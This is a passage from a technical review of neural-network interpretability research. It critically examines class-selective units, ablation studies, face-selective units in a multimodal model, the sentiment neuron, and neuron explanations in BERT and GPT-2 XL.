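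4. So studying interpretable units may mislead us about how networks work.

The experiments directly support only the claim about damage. The claim that interpretable units are class-selective units comes from the blog post, which uses the two terms interchangeably. The blog post leaves out a caveat in the paper that should have prevented this. Morcos and colleagues had measured selectivity only for classes, and said it was unclear whether their results would extend to units selective for other features.

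Many units that are easy to name have low class selectivity. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit that fired equally for all the animals and for none of the vehicles would be easy to interpret, but its index would be only (10 − 6)/(10 + 6 − 2), or 0.29. A unit that fired equally for three animals and three vehicles would look like the blog post's confusing neuron, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the animal unit because both have the same index. A unit for wheels, fur or curves would also count as unselective if the feature appeared in several classes.

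Some of the blog post's examples fall outside the experiment for the same reason. Morcos and Barrett mention sentiment neurons and parentheses neurons, found in networks that process text. OpenAI's language model was trained to predict text, not to label sentiment. Google's original cat neuron came from a network trained without labels. An experiment on the trained classes of three image classifiers is weak evidence about any of these neurons.

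A high index doesn't make a unit interpretable, either. Gale and colleagues tested this in AlexNet by generating 100 images that strongly excited each unit and asking people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. They counted a unit as interpretable if at least 80% of the people who saw its images said yes. Only 3.1% of the units passed in the first fully connected layer, where high indices are common, and 4.3%, or about 11 units, passed in the last convolutional layer.

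Even for the units that people judged interpretable, their label usually differed from the index's class, which is the class with the highest mean activation. The two matched for 18.9% of the interpretable units in the fully connected layer and for none in the convolutional layer. One unit's images looked like dogs to everyone who saw them, but the index's class was "monitor". The test undercounts interpretable units, because people had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. It still shows that the index cannot replace human interpretation, at least in AlexNet.

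### No more damage, but to what?

The claim about damage has better support. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, dispute DeepMind's conclusions about interpretability but confirm that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicts how removing it affects overall accuracy. However, this measure of importance is inherently biased against selective units.

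Suppose a network sorts images into ten equally common classes. Unit A fires only for dogs, and unit B fires for dogs and four other classes. Removing either unit raises the loss by 0.5 on every image that excites it and changes nothing on the others. The average loss rises by 0.05 without unit A and by 0.25 without unit B. Unit B therefore appears five times as important, even though removing either unit raises the loss on dog photographs equally. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, removing a unit that fires for only one class would raise the average loss by 0.0005.

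Averaging the damage over all classes is a reasonable way to find units the network as a whole can spare, but a poor way to test whether a cat neuron matters for recognising cats, which most people would take to be the blog post's subject. Zhou and colleagues measured the damage class by class and found that removing a single unit could seriously harm recognition of a few classes.

Two of the DeepMind researchers soon accepted part of this point. In a November 2018 review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke report a significant but fairly weak correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.22, between a unit's selectivity and the effect of deleting it on the class that suffers most, rather than on overall accuracy. Some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but many others were unimportant. The choice of score therefore accounts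 for only part of the original finding.

Redundancy may account for some of the rest, since removing one of several interchangeable cat units does little harm. Leavitt and Morcos later cited this as one reason why removing single units can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a property matters. They also pointed out that the method shows only what happens when a trained network loses a unit it had learned to work with, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units.

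### Would studying them mislead?

Even if the interpretable units were exactly the class-selective ones and the damage measure were beyond criticism, the finding would be that they matter about as much as other units. They would still be worth studying, but a researcher who studied only the most selective units would miss many others that are just as important to the network. Morcos and Barrett therefore have good reason to say that we must look beyond the most easily interpretable neurons.

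The warning that such methods may be misleading could mean that selective units are a biased sample, so a picture of the network based on them would be incomplete. The experiment supports this. The warning could also mean that the descriptions of those units are wrong, but the experiment does not test that. A unit's optimised image may accurately show what excites the unit even if the network can do without that unit. Researchers can also make such an image for any unit, including one with a low class selectivity index, so a result about selective units does not evaluate the method itself.

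The damage caused by removing a unit is also a doubtful guide to how much we can learn from it. If a network has several interchangeable cat units, removing one changes nothing, but studying it may still help us learn how the network recognises cats. A unit that supplies the same constant for every image may be indispensable, even though we may learn nothing from it about cats or any other class.

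Morcos and colleagues did establish that selectivity and causal importance can differ for many neurons in working networks, so researchers have to measure each separately. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026), which cites the DeepMind result, found a similar mismatch in neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy corruption of images. Restoring 36 of these neurons did not improve the network's reconstruction of the image.

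The DeepMind study did not test what a unit's activity means to the rest of the network, which cannot be determined from a rise in average loss. In a ten-class test set, removing one unit might raise the loss by 0.5 on cat photographs alone, while removing another might raise it by 0.05 on every photograph. The average rise is the same, but only the first result suggests that later layers use the unit's activity as information about cats. To determine what a unit's activity means, a researcher would need to see which errors appear when the unit is removed, and also activate the unit artificially.

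In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) set out a more demanding experiment. They state the hypothesis that selective neurons matter in several versions, each easier to refute than the last. One version, which they rate only "average", predicts that removing such neurons will lower test accuracy, which is close to what the 2018 study tested. Their strong version predicts, for example, that removing a neuron selective for curves will damage performance on images that contain round objects, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on curve information spread over many neurons. In that case, removing a direction that combines several units should do more damage than removing any single unit.

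This design would correct two problems, looking only at classes and averaging over unrelated images. It would still not show what a unit represents when two features nearly always occur together. The fur unit would pass the test for fur, but on ordinary photographs it would also pass the test for dogs.

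## Later vision experiments that qualified the 2018 result

DeepMind's experiment scored every unit by its effect on the whole network, and it removed units only from trained networks. Some later researchers measured the damage class by class, and others altered the training to find out whether a network needs class-selective units at all.

### The bed unit

Three months after DeepMind's blog post, Zhou and colleagues repeated the deletions and measured accuracy separately for each class. One of their networks was a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Its last convolutional layer contains a unit that fires most for beds. When they removed that unit, accuracy across all the places fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15.

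The test set has 200 photographs of each place, so the overall fall is simply the average of the 365 separate falls:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{365}\sum_{k=1}^{365}\Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the accuracy lost on class $k$. Losing 23 points on youth hostels lowers the average by only 0.06 points, and losing 15 on bedrooms lowers it by 0.04. The network correctly classifies 46 fewer photographs of youth hostels and 30 fewer of bedrooms, which together make up about half of the net loss of roughly 150 photographs in a test set of 73,000.

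Other units resemble the bed unit. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points, and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". More than half of the units in that layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

The largest of 365 drops in accuracy will look impressive even if the drops are mostly noise. One reason to think they aren't is that the harmed classes match what the removed units respond to, whereas the few classes that improved slightly after a removal had no such connection. We would also expect these specific errors if later layers use the unit's activity as evidence of a bed or a waterfall, so the errors are some evidence of what the unit represents as well as of its importance.

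Zhou and colleagues also compared units with random directions. They rotated a layer's activation space at random, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero and rotated everything back, which removes a random mixture of units instead of a single unit. In a layer with two units, a photograph of a bed might give activations of (10, 0). Removing the direction that weights both units equally changes these to (5, −5), so the first unit keeps half of its bed signal and the second takes a value it could never have in the intact network. In a layer with 256 units, a random direction gives any one unit so little weight that removing the direction leaves most units almost unchanged.

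Removing a single unit hurt performance on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, in both AlexNet and the newer ResNet18. Information about particular classes is therefore more concentrated in units than in random directions. A carefully chosen combination of units might still do more damage than any single unit, but comparing units with random directions doesn't test this.

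To see how many units a class depends on, Zhou and colleagues removed the unit whose loss lowered its accuracy most, then the next most damaging, and so on. On average, removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. The size of the drop is informative, even though choosing the most damaging units was bound to have more effect than choosing at random. The intact network classifies about half of its photographs correctly, so losing ten units out of 256 destroys most of its ability to recognise a typical class.

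The relationship that DeepMind had reported also reversed when the damage was scored differently. Among the same units in the same network, removing a more class-selective unit reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more.

Selectivity was much less useful for predicting which class would suffer most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the place network and tested it on units from two others. The classifier identified the worst-hit class 38.1% of the time from a unit's selectivity for every class, 38.7% from the unit's overlap with labelled concepts such as "bed", and only 39.1% from the available measures combined. A random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time, so these measures do contain information about a unit's effects.

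Leavitt and Morcos later noted that the class a unit prefers is not always the class that the network recognises less well when the unit is removed. Removing the bed unit, for example, impaired recognition of youth hostels more than bedrooms, perhaps because bedrooms contain more of the other things that the network can use to recognise them.

Training also affects how much a class depends on a single unit. Zhou and colleagues trained another copy of the place network with dropout on the last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of its feature maps in each training step. Removing a single unit from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-hit class, and Network Dissection identified far fewer interpretable units there. The layer below became more specialised, apparently compensating for the change, and the network's accuracy was 2 points lower. Whether a network contains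 a unit like the bed unit therefore depends partly on dropout, which engineers usually set for other reasons.

### Layers, features and levels of activity

Other researchers kept DeepMind's basic procedure but changed how they ranked the units, what kind of selectivity they measured or how many units they removed.

Amjad and colleagues removed units cumulatively, one layer at a time, in an order set by their mutual information with the class or by a measure called Kullback–Leibler selectivity:

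$$\max_{y}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(r\mid y)\,\|\,P(r)\big)$$

This measure compares the distribution of a unit's responses $r$ for one class $y$ with their distribution for all images, and takes the largest difference over the classes. Unit A fires for every dog image and no others. Dogs make up a tenth of all images, so it scores $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. Unit B fires for dogs and four other classes, which together make up half of all images, so it scores 1 bit. The measure ranks A above B, as the class selectivity index does.

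In fully connected networks with rectified units, removing the highest-ranked units of a layer first usually did more damage than removing units at random. But in one layer of a network that classified small pictures of clothing, removing the least selective units first also did more damage than random removal. With sigmoid units, whose activations vary smoothly between 0 and 1, a unit's rank was only weakly related to the damage caused by removing it.

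Two layers of a CIFAR-10 network show why the number of units removed matters. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 units were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. In the fourth hidden layer, the 100 highest-ranked units were enough for full accuracy, but the network failed completely only after researchers removed about 250. Removing a single unit from the fourth layer would therefore do very little damage, however selective the unit was.

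Jumpei Ukita's *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition* (2018) tested selectivity for a feature, the angle of an edge, rather than for a class. According to Amjad and colleagues, removing orientation-selective units from early layers harmed classification more than removing unselective ones, while removing units from deep layers had little overall effect. Leavitt and Morcos describe orientation selectivity as far less abstract than class selectivity, but accept that the study shows that some kinds of selectivity are important. The result is compatible with DeepMind's, since an edge detector that serves almost every class has a low class selectivity index.

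Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, studied what selective units do for the classes they don't prefer. They removed units one at a time from two fully connected layers of AlexNet and of VGG-19, a deeper classifier, and tested each network on the five photographs it handled best from each of 1,000 classes. In the first of these layers in AlexNet, removing more selective units did less damage, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and damage. In the second, the correlation was only −0.09. DeepMind had found no relationship in its later layers, and Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in the networks or their training may explain the contrast.

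Removing some selective units even improved the average loss slightly. Kanda and colleagues examined 597 such units in AlexNet, all with above-median selectivity. Removing one typically made the network worse on the unit's preferred class and better on the others. The improvement on the others was almost guaranteed, because they had picked units whose removal lowered the average loss. The harm to the preferred class did not follow from this selection, and it shows that a unit can be useful for one class even when removing it lowers the average loss.

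When they removed many units at once, the network did best if the remaining units were a mix of selective and non-selective ones. "Non-selective" is relative here, since the median selectivity index in these layers was about 0.9. Their example of a non-selective unit has an index of 0.71, which a unit would get if it fired equally for about 170 of the 1,000 classes and never for the rest.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, considered a unit's average activity together with its selectivity. For each class they tested, they sorted a layer's units into four bands by how much more the units responded to that class than to others, then split each band into four by average activation, which gave 16 groups of equal size. They trained a linear probe on each group's activations to recognise the class. Then they set the group's activations to zero and counted how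 many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the classes.

In all four networks tested, removing the group of units that was both the most selective and the most active did the most damage. When this group was removed from AlexNet's third convolutional layer, "bookcase" fell by nearly 300 places on average in the network's ranking of labels for photographs of bookcases. For the junco, a small bird, the fall never exceeded 60 places. Selective units with low activity mattered much less, so averaging over all selective units would make selectivity look weakly related to importance, as it had in earlier studies.

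The probes ranked the groups differently. They were most accurate for groups that responded either much more or much less to the target class than to other classes. Removing the groups that responded much less did not affect the network's ability to identify the class. Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes may often pick out directions with little effect on performance.

Their method makes this conclusion less secure. A unit that is nearly silent for juncos is already close to zero in a photograph of a junco, so setting it to zero there changes very little. The unit may lower the probability of "junco" when the photograph shows some other bird. Removing it would then cause the network to label other birds as juncos, but Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on photographs of the target class. Setting units to zero also partly explains the importance of highly active units, because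 it changes their activations more. Fixing the units at their mean activations, and also counting photographs wrongly labelled as juncos, would be a fairer test of the groups that the probes could decode.

### Training networks without class selectivity

All these experiments began with a finished network. Leavitt and Morcos asked whether a network needs to learn class-selective units in the first place. They added a second term to the usual training loss:

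$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

In the first term, $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$. In the second, $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity index, averaged over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. The researcher chooses $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity; a positive $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. At $\alpha = -1$, for example, lowering the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 takes 0.13 off the loss, so the total still falls if classification loss rises by less than 0.13.

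Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and two other networks on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

| Network | Change in average class selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
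| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20-fold | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10-fold | Fell by about 1 point |

ResNet18 therefore did best with less class selectivity than it normally learns, and it could lose about two-thirds of its selectivity without performing worse. The ResNet20 result is more striking because the network was nearly as accurate as before with an average selectivity index close to zero, which means that at most a few of its units could have been highly selective.

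Increasing selectivity was harmful at every strength tested in ResNet18. At the strongest setting, $\alpha = 5$, accuracy fell to about 25%, and ResNet20 deteriorated even more. Most units still responded to at least 80% of images at a setting where accuracy had already dropped, so units raising their index by falling silent for almost every image can't fully explain the drop. Rewarding selectivity only in the last three layers gave similar results, so damage to the early layers, whose general-purpose edge and texture detectors serve every class, can't be the whole explanation either.

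The penalty might also have hidden the selectivity instead of removing it. Information about dogs could move from single units to weighted combinations of units, where later layers could still use it. A constant offset would also hide selectivity. Adding 90 to all of unit A's activations would lower its index from 1 to (100 − 90)/(100 + 90), or 0.05, but a later layer could recover the original signal by subtracting 90.

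The first of Leavitt and Morcos's two checks used canonical correlation analysis, which matches weighted combinations of units in one network with weighted combinations in another. It treats two layers as identical if they differ only by a rotation, a change of scale or an offset. Copies of ResNet18 trained with the penalty were more like one another than like copies trained without it, except at the weakest setting. The penalty had therefore done more than rearrange the same information.

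For the second check, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest class selectivity, after shifting the activations along each direction so that the lowest was zero. This would reveal selectivity hidden in combinations of neurons or by offsets. They found less selectivity under stronger penalties, which is good evidence that the penalty had reduced selectivity rather than hidden it.

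However, the search always found more selectivity than the units had, and in the last two convolutional layers the amount hardly depended on the penalty. Class-selective directions had survived near the output. The final layer has to produce a separate score for each class, so the layers just before it must contain the information in a form it can use. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that networks can do without class-selective units than that they can do without class-selective directions.

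Removing a unit shows how much a trained network depends on it, whereas penalising selectivity during training shows whether a network could have learned the task without such selective units. The place classifier depends on its bed unit to recognise youth hostels. That would be consistent with another classifier, trained under the penalty, recognising them just as well from a combination of less selective units.

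In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos infer that studying the class selectivity of single neurons "may be a red herring" for anyone trying to understand how networks function. That warning is reasonable for someone who wants to know why image classifiers work in general, but much less convincing for someone studying a particular network that learned class-selective units and relies on them. For example, we may well need to know about the place classifier's bed unit to explain why the classifier recognises one youth hostel and misses another.

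Leavitt and Morcos also acknowledge that all their networks were convolutional image classifiers, and that the results may not extend to other tasks. They penalised only selectivity for classes, so a network trained under the penalty could still have many units selective for fur, wheels or vertical edges. The starting level of selectivity was not high either. On Tiny ImageNet, a unit that fired equally for 97 of the 200 classes and for no others would have an index of 0.35, and one that fired equally for 128 would have an index of 0.22. The improvement in accuracy thus came from making fairly broad units somewhat broader, so it is weak evidence about units with a single clear preference.

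Selectivity may also have benefits that ordinary test images don't reveal. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) considers networks that must recognise a familiar object from an angle at which they have never seen it. It argues that selective neurons help if they are also invariant to viewpoint. A neuron that responds to a Ford Thunderbird from every angle would respond to it from a new angle too. The paper combines the two properties in a specialisation score:

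$$\Gamma = \sqrt{\text{selectivity} \times \text{invariance}}$$

A neuron scores zero if either property is zero. The class selectivity index does not measure invariance. In a follow-up study, however, Leavitt and Morcos report that networks with less class selectivity performed better on images corrupted in naturalistic ways. Whether selectivity helps with unfamiliar images may depend on what makes them unfamiliar.

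### Suppressing and driving face units

Researchers can also activate units instead of removing them, and this is often better evidence of what the units represent. Leavitt and Morcos give GAN dissection, published by David Bau and colleagues in 2019, as an example of a good causal test. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, learns to produce realistic pictures by being trained against a second network that tries to distinguish its pictures from real ones. Bau and colleagues found sets of units that control whether things such as windows or people appear in the generated pictures. Leavitt and Morcos consider this stronger evidence than showing that some units are active whenever a picture contains windows. The test also avoids the problem of averaging over hundreds of classes, because the effect of changing the units is visible in the picture.

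More recent work has concentrated on categories that have their own regions in the human brain. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks trained on images without category labels. The networks still developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words, and removing the units for different categories caused different recognition problems. Networks can therefore develop selective units whose removal has specific effects without being trained on labels.

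In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) suppressed and drove such units. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes in text, images and sound, and assigned each unit a position on a flat sheet that represents the brain's surface. They then trained the model further with an extra loss term that favours similar responses in neighbouring units. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, developed clusters of units that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or objects. AlKhamissi and colleagues located these clusters with the same videos that neuroscientists use to find the corresponding regions in people.

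To change what the model perceives, they calculated a direction for each category $c$:

$$\mathbf{v}_c = \text{mean activation for } c \;-\; \text{mean activation for all other categories}$$

They suppressed a category by subtracting a multiple of this vector from the activations of the units most selective for it, and stimulated it by adding one. When they suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images, the model's accuracy at identifying faces fell almost to zero, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects remained largely intact. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face identification almost unaffected.

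Driving had the opposite effect. When AlKhamissi and colleagues drove 15% of the face-selective units, the model's output indicated a face for nearly every stimulus, whatever it showed. Driving the units for bodies, scenes and objects had similar but much weaker effects.

The units in the face cluster were not especially selective when AlKhamissi and colleagues first located it. Their average preference for faces had a d-prime of only 0.36, so their responses to faces and to other things overlapped heavily. As a group, however, face-selective units had a decisive effect on whether the model reported a face.

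AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that these units are both necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces. The evidence for sufficiency is good, because driving the units produced the specific error we would expect if their activity means *face*. The case for necessity is less direct, because suppressing the units by subtraction does more than remove their information. Suppose a unit's average activation is 3 for faces and 1 for other things, so that its component of the face vector is 2. Subtracting the vector once lowers the unit's activation for a face from 3 to 1, its usual value for other things. This removes the evidence that a face is present and also gives later layers false evidence that none is. Setting the units to their overall averages would show whether the model can still recognise faces when these units carry no information about whether one is present.

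Subtracting the vector also pushes the unit down to −1 when the model sees an object, which is further from its usual range. Accuracy on objects held up anyway, which is stronger evidence that the units are specific to faces than a milder intervention would have given. But the face vector contains everything that distinguished the face videos from the others, which might include hair, skin or the presence of a person. The model chose among a few broad categories, so we can't tell from its reports of a face which of these the units' activity means.

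The experiments also shift groups of units along a direction that combines all of them, so they are closer to a test of distributed selectivity than to DeepMind's deletions. Arranging the units on a sheet makes it easy to target a compact region, as in experiments on brains, but AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that researchers can make similar interventions in models without this arrangement.

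AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the model's face cluster with the brain's face region, the fusiform face area (FFA). They averaged the responses of each to ten kinds of stimulus, and the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.88. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, compared responses to 515 individual images in 35 other networks and in nine category-selective brain regions of eight people. They found robust category-selective units in every trained network but not in the untrained ones.

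The same region's responses to the images in two different people had a median correlation of 0.71 for the overall response and 0.47 for the finer pattern of activity. Between the networks' units and the human regions, the figures were 0.56 and 0.21, and no network reached the level of agreement between people. Dipani and Ratan Murty also report that the selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain's responses. This finding does not concern the network's own ability to recognise faces, so it does not contradict the results from Topo-Omni.

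The differences between networks and brains were systematic. The FFA responds about equally to human and animal faces, but the networks' face units did not reproduce this. A human region that prefers scenes responds less to scenes that contain people, and the networks' scene units did not match this either. Researchers had chosen the units and the brain regions with the same standard test and given them the same names, but the two responded differently to images such as a dog's face or a street full of people.

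## Named neurons in language models

The most famous named neuron in a language model is the "sentiment neuron", which OpenAI researchers found in 2017 in a network trained on Amazon product reviews. They used it to classify reviews and overwrote its value to change the tone of generated text. Two other researchers later found that removing it from a classifier hardly reduced accuracy. We need to know which network each experiment changed to tell whether these results conflict.

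### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million reviews, without labels for which ones were positive. The network processes text one character at a time, updates 4,096 stored numbers after each character, and uses them to predict the next character.

They then fed the 4,096 numbers left at the end of a text into a separate, simple classifier, which computes a weighted sum of them. They trained this classifier on labelled reviews with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units towards zero. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them predicted sentiment very well by itself.

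For film reviews from IMDB, the neuron's final values formed two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off between the groups classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the neuron holds almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains.

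The researchers also had the model generate reviews while holding the neuron at 1 or −1. At 1, the model produced praise for hammocks and well-fitting trousers, and at −1 it produced mostly complaints about broken or useless products. Some of the negative reviews contained cheerful sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

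The neuron's high accuracy shows that it is selective for sentiment, but only the overwriting shows that the model uses the neuron. The change in tone also suggests that the neuron's activity means *positive* or *negative*, but the evidence for this change is a handful of sample reviews. Radford and colleagues did not report how often the tone changed, or what happened when they overwrote other neurons.

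### Removing the neuron from a classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, repeated the classification with and without the neuron on four collections of reviews: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), short film reviews (MR), customer reviews (CR) and IMDB.

| Accuracy (%) | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 neurons | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
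| Without the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and slightly raised it on SST. On IMDB, the neuron alone did almost as well as the other 4,095 neurons together. So the other neurons also hold plenty of information about sentiment. Radford and colleagues missed this because they compared the neuron only with the full set.

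Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers for SST, each on 100 neurons chosen at random, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. They concluded that the neuron does not contain most of the knowledge needed to detect sentiment. But the neuron is still unusual if matching it takes nearly 100 random neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos describe this experiment as an ablation with equivocal effects. They find it hard to reconcile with work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2019, in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model, and then trained a new classifier on the remaining inputs. The language model had already read each review with the neuron working normally. Since each update of the model's state depends on the previous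 state, the sentiment neuron may have supplied some of the information that the classifier found in the other neurons.

The experiment therefore shows that the information is redundant at the end of a review, but does not measure the neuron's causal importance to the language model. A researcher could measure that by fixing the neuron at its average value while the model reads and checking how much worse the model predicts the next character. Neither paper reports this test. The results are compatible, since a neuron can influence what a model writes even if a new classifier does not need it.

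Another of Donnelly and Roegiest's experiments is relevant to what the neuron's activity means. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the final values fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. The final values evidently depend heavily on the last few words. This experiment did not isolate the sentiment neuron, but Radford and colleagues had described that neuron as a running estimate of *local* sentiment.

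Suppose the neuron's activity rises when a scathing review ends with "Wonderful". This is an error if the activity means *this review is favourable*, but not if it means *the most recent words are favourable*. In the second case, the error is in the classifier, which uses the activity to label the whole review. The second reading fits the network's training better, because recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next character.

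### One neuron in three datasets

Radford and colleagues began with a concept, sentiment, and found a neuron that matched it. Researchers often start with a neuron instead and read the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that this method can suggest a different meaning for the same neuron in each collection of text.

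Their main example is neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Among questions from Quora, it responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to those that began with a date and described historical events. In novels, it responded most strongly to characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had looked at only one collection would have had a clear and apparently well-supported name for the neuron.

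To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 randomly chosen neurons, using more than 600,000 sentences from four collections. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held the ten that most activated a neuron or ten random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, but in only 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

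The geometry of the layer explains much of this. BERT places similar sentences close together and sentences from different collections in different regions. The invented values below show how one neuron can pick out unrelated groups of sentences.

| Collection | Group of sentences | Neuron's activation | Activation of a second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | Questions about songs | 0.8 | 0.5 |
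| Quora | Questions about mathematics | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Wikipedia | Sentences that begin with a date | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Wikipedia | Census figures | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The Quora sentences that most activate the first neuron are all about songs, and the Wikipedia sentences that most activate it all begin with dates. Each list looks coherent because similar sentences have similar activations. But we need the second neuron to distinguish songs from dates, because the first does not.

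Random directions in BERT's final layer produced patterns just as often, in 82% of sets. In AlexNet, by contrast, Network Dissection found that replacing units with random combinations removed most of the detectors. This difference may arise because BERT's final activations can be negative, so Whittington and Dorrell's efficiency argument for giving each unit its own quantity does not apply.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found some consistent meanings. They sorted each of four text collections into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether words became steadily more or less common as activation rose. In any one collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance. A neuron's name therefore needs testing on varied text, but some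 names would pass.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons associated with predicting a particular next token may escape the illusion, since they should promote that token in any context. The examples that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two kinds of text, which partly supports the argument, although the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still respond most strongly only in certain contexts.

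### Explanations as predictions

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it, then calculating the correlation between the predicted and actual values. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested these explanations both as predictions of when a neuron fires and as claims about its causal effect.

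The first test covered 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. Each explanation was taken to mean that the neuron has a positive activation for everything that fits the description and for nothing else. The neurons fired on 64% of the texts that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the texts they fired on fit the description. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday.

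An inaccurate explanation can score well because the scoring used only ten texts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of finding it among the five random texts is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost always go unnoticed.

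Huang and colleagues' standard is strict because it counts any positive activation, however weak, as firing. A neuron that responded strongly to years and very faintly to many other things would do badly. Still, people usually take an explanation such as "days of the week" to mean that the neuron fires on "Thursday", and the test shows how often such readings are wrong.

### Explanations as causal claims

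In the second test, Huang and colleagues used tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They replaced a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the rest of the network gets the year from that neuron, the answer should change to 2001. This is counterfactual replacement with a specific prediction of the new answer, so it tests content as well as causal importance.

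They applied the test to groups of neurons as well as single ones, with tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places. They selected neurons by the scores of the relevant explanations, at random, or by how well the neurons' activations matched the concept in the test inputs. Neurons selected by explanation score had about as little effect as random ones, except for numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons selected by their activations had far more effect. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

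Selectivity predicted causal effect here, but the written explanations described selectivity poorly. The comparison gives the activation method an advantage, because its neurons were chosen using the same inputs as the test. Still, it shows that the tasks were possible for well-chosen groups of neurons.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way. This is weaker evidence against single neurons than it may seem. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for every year and 0 for everything else. "Years" describes it perfectly, but replacing its activation for 2023 with its activation for 2000 changes nothing, because both are 5. To test this neuron, we have to replace its activation for a year with its activation for something else, such as "college", which their design also allows. Even then, the model's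 answer may not change if other neurons carry the same information.

### Language units

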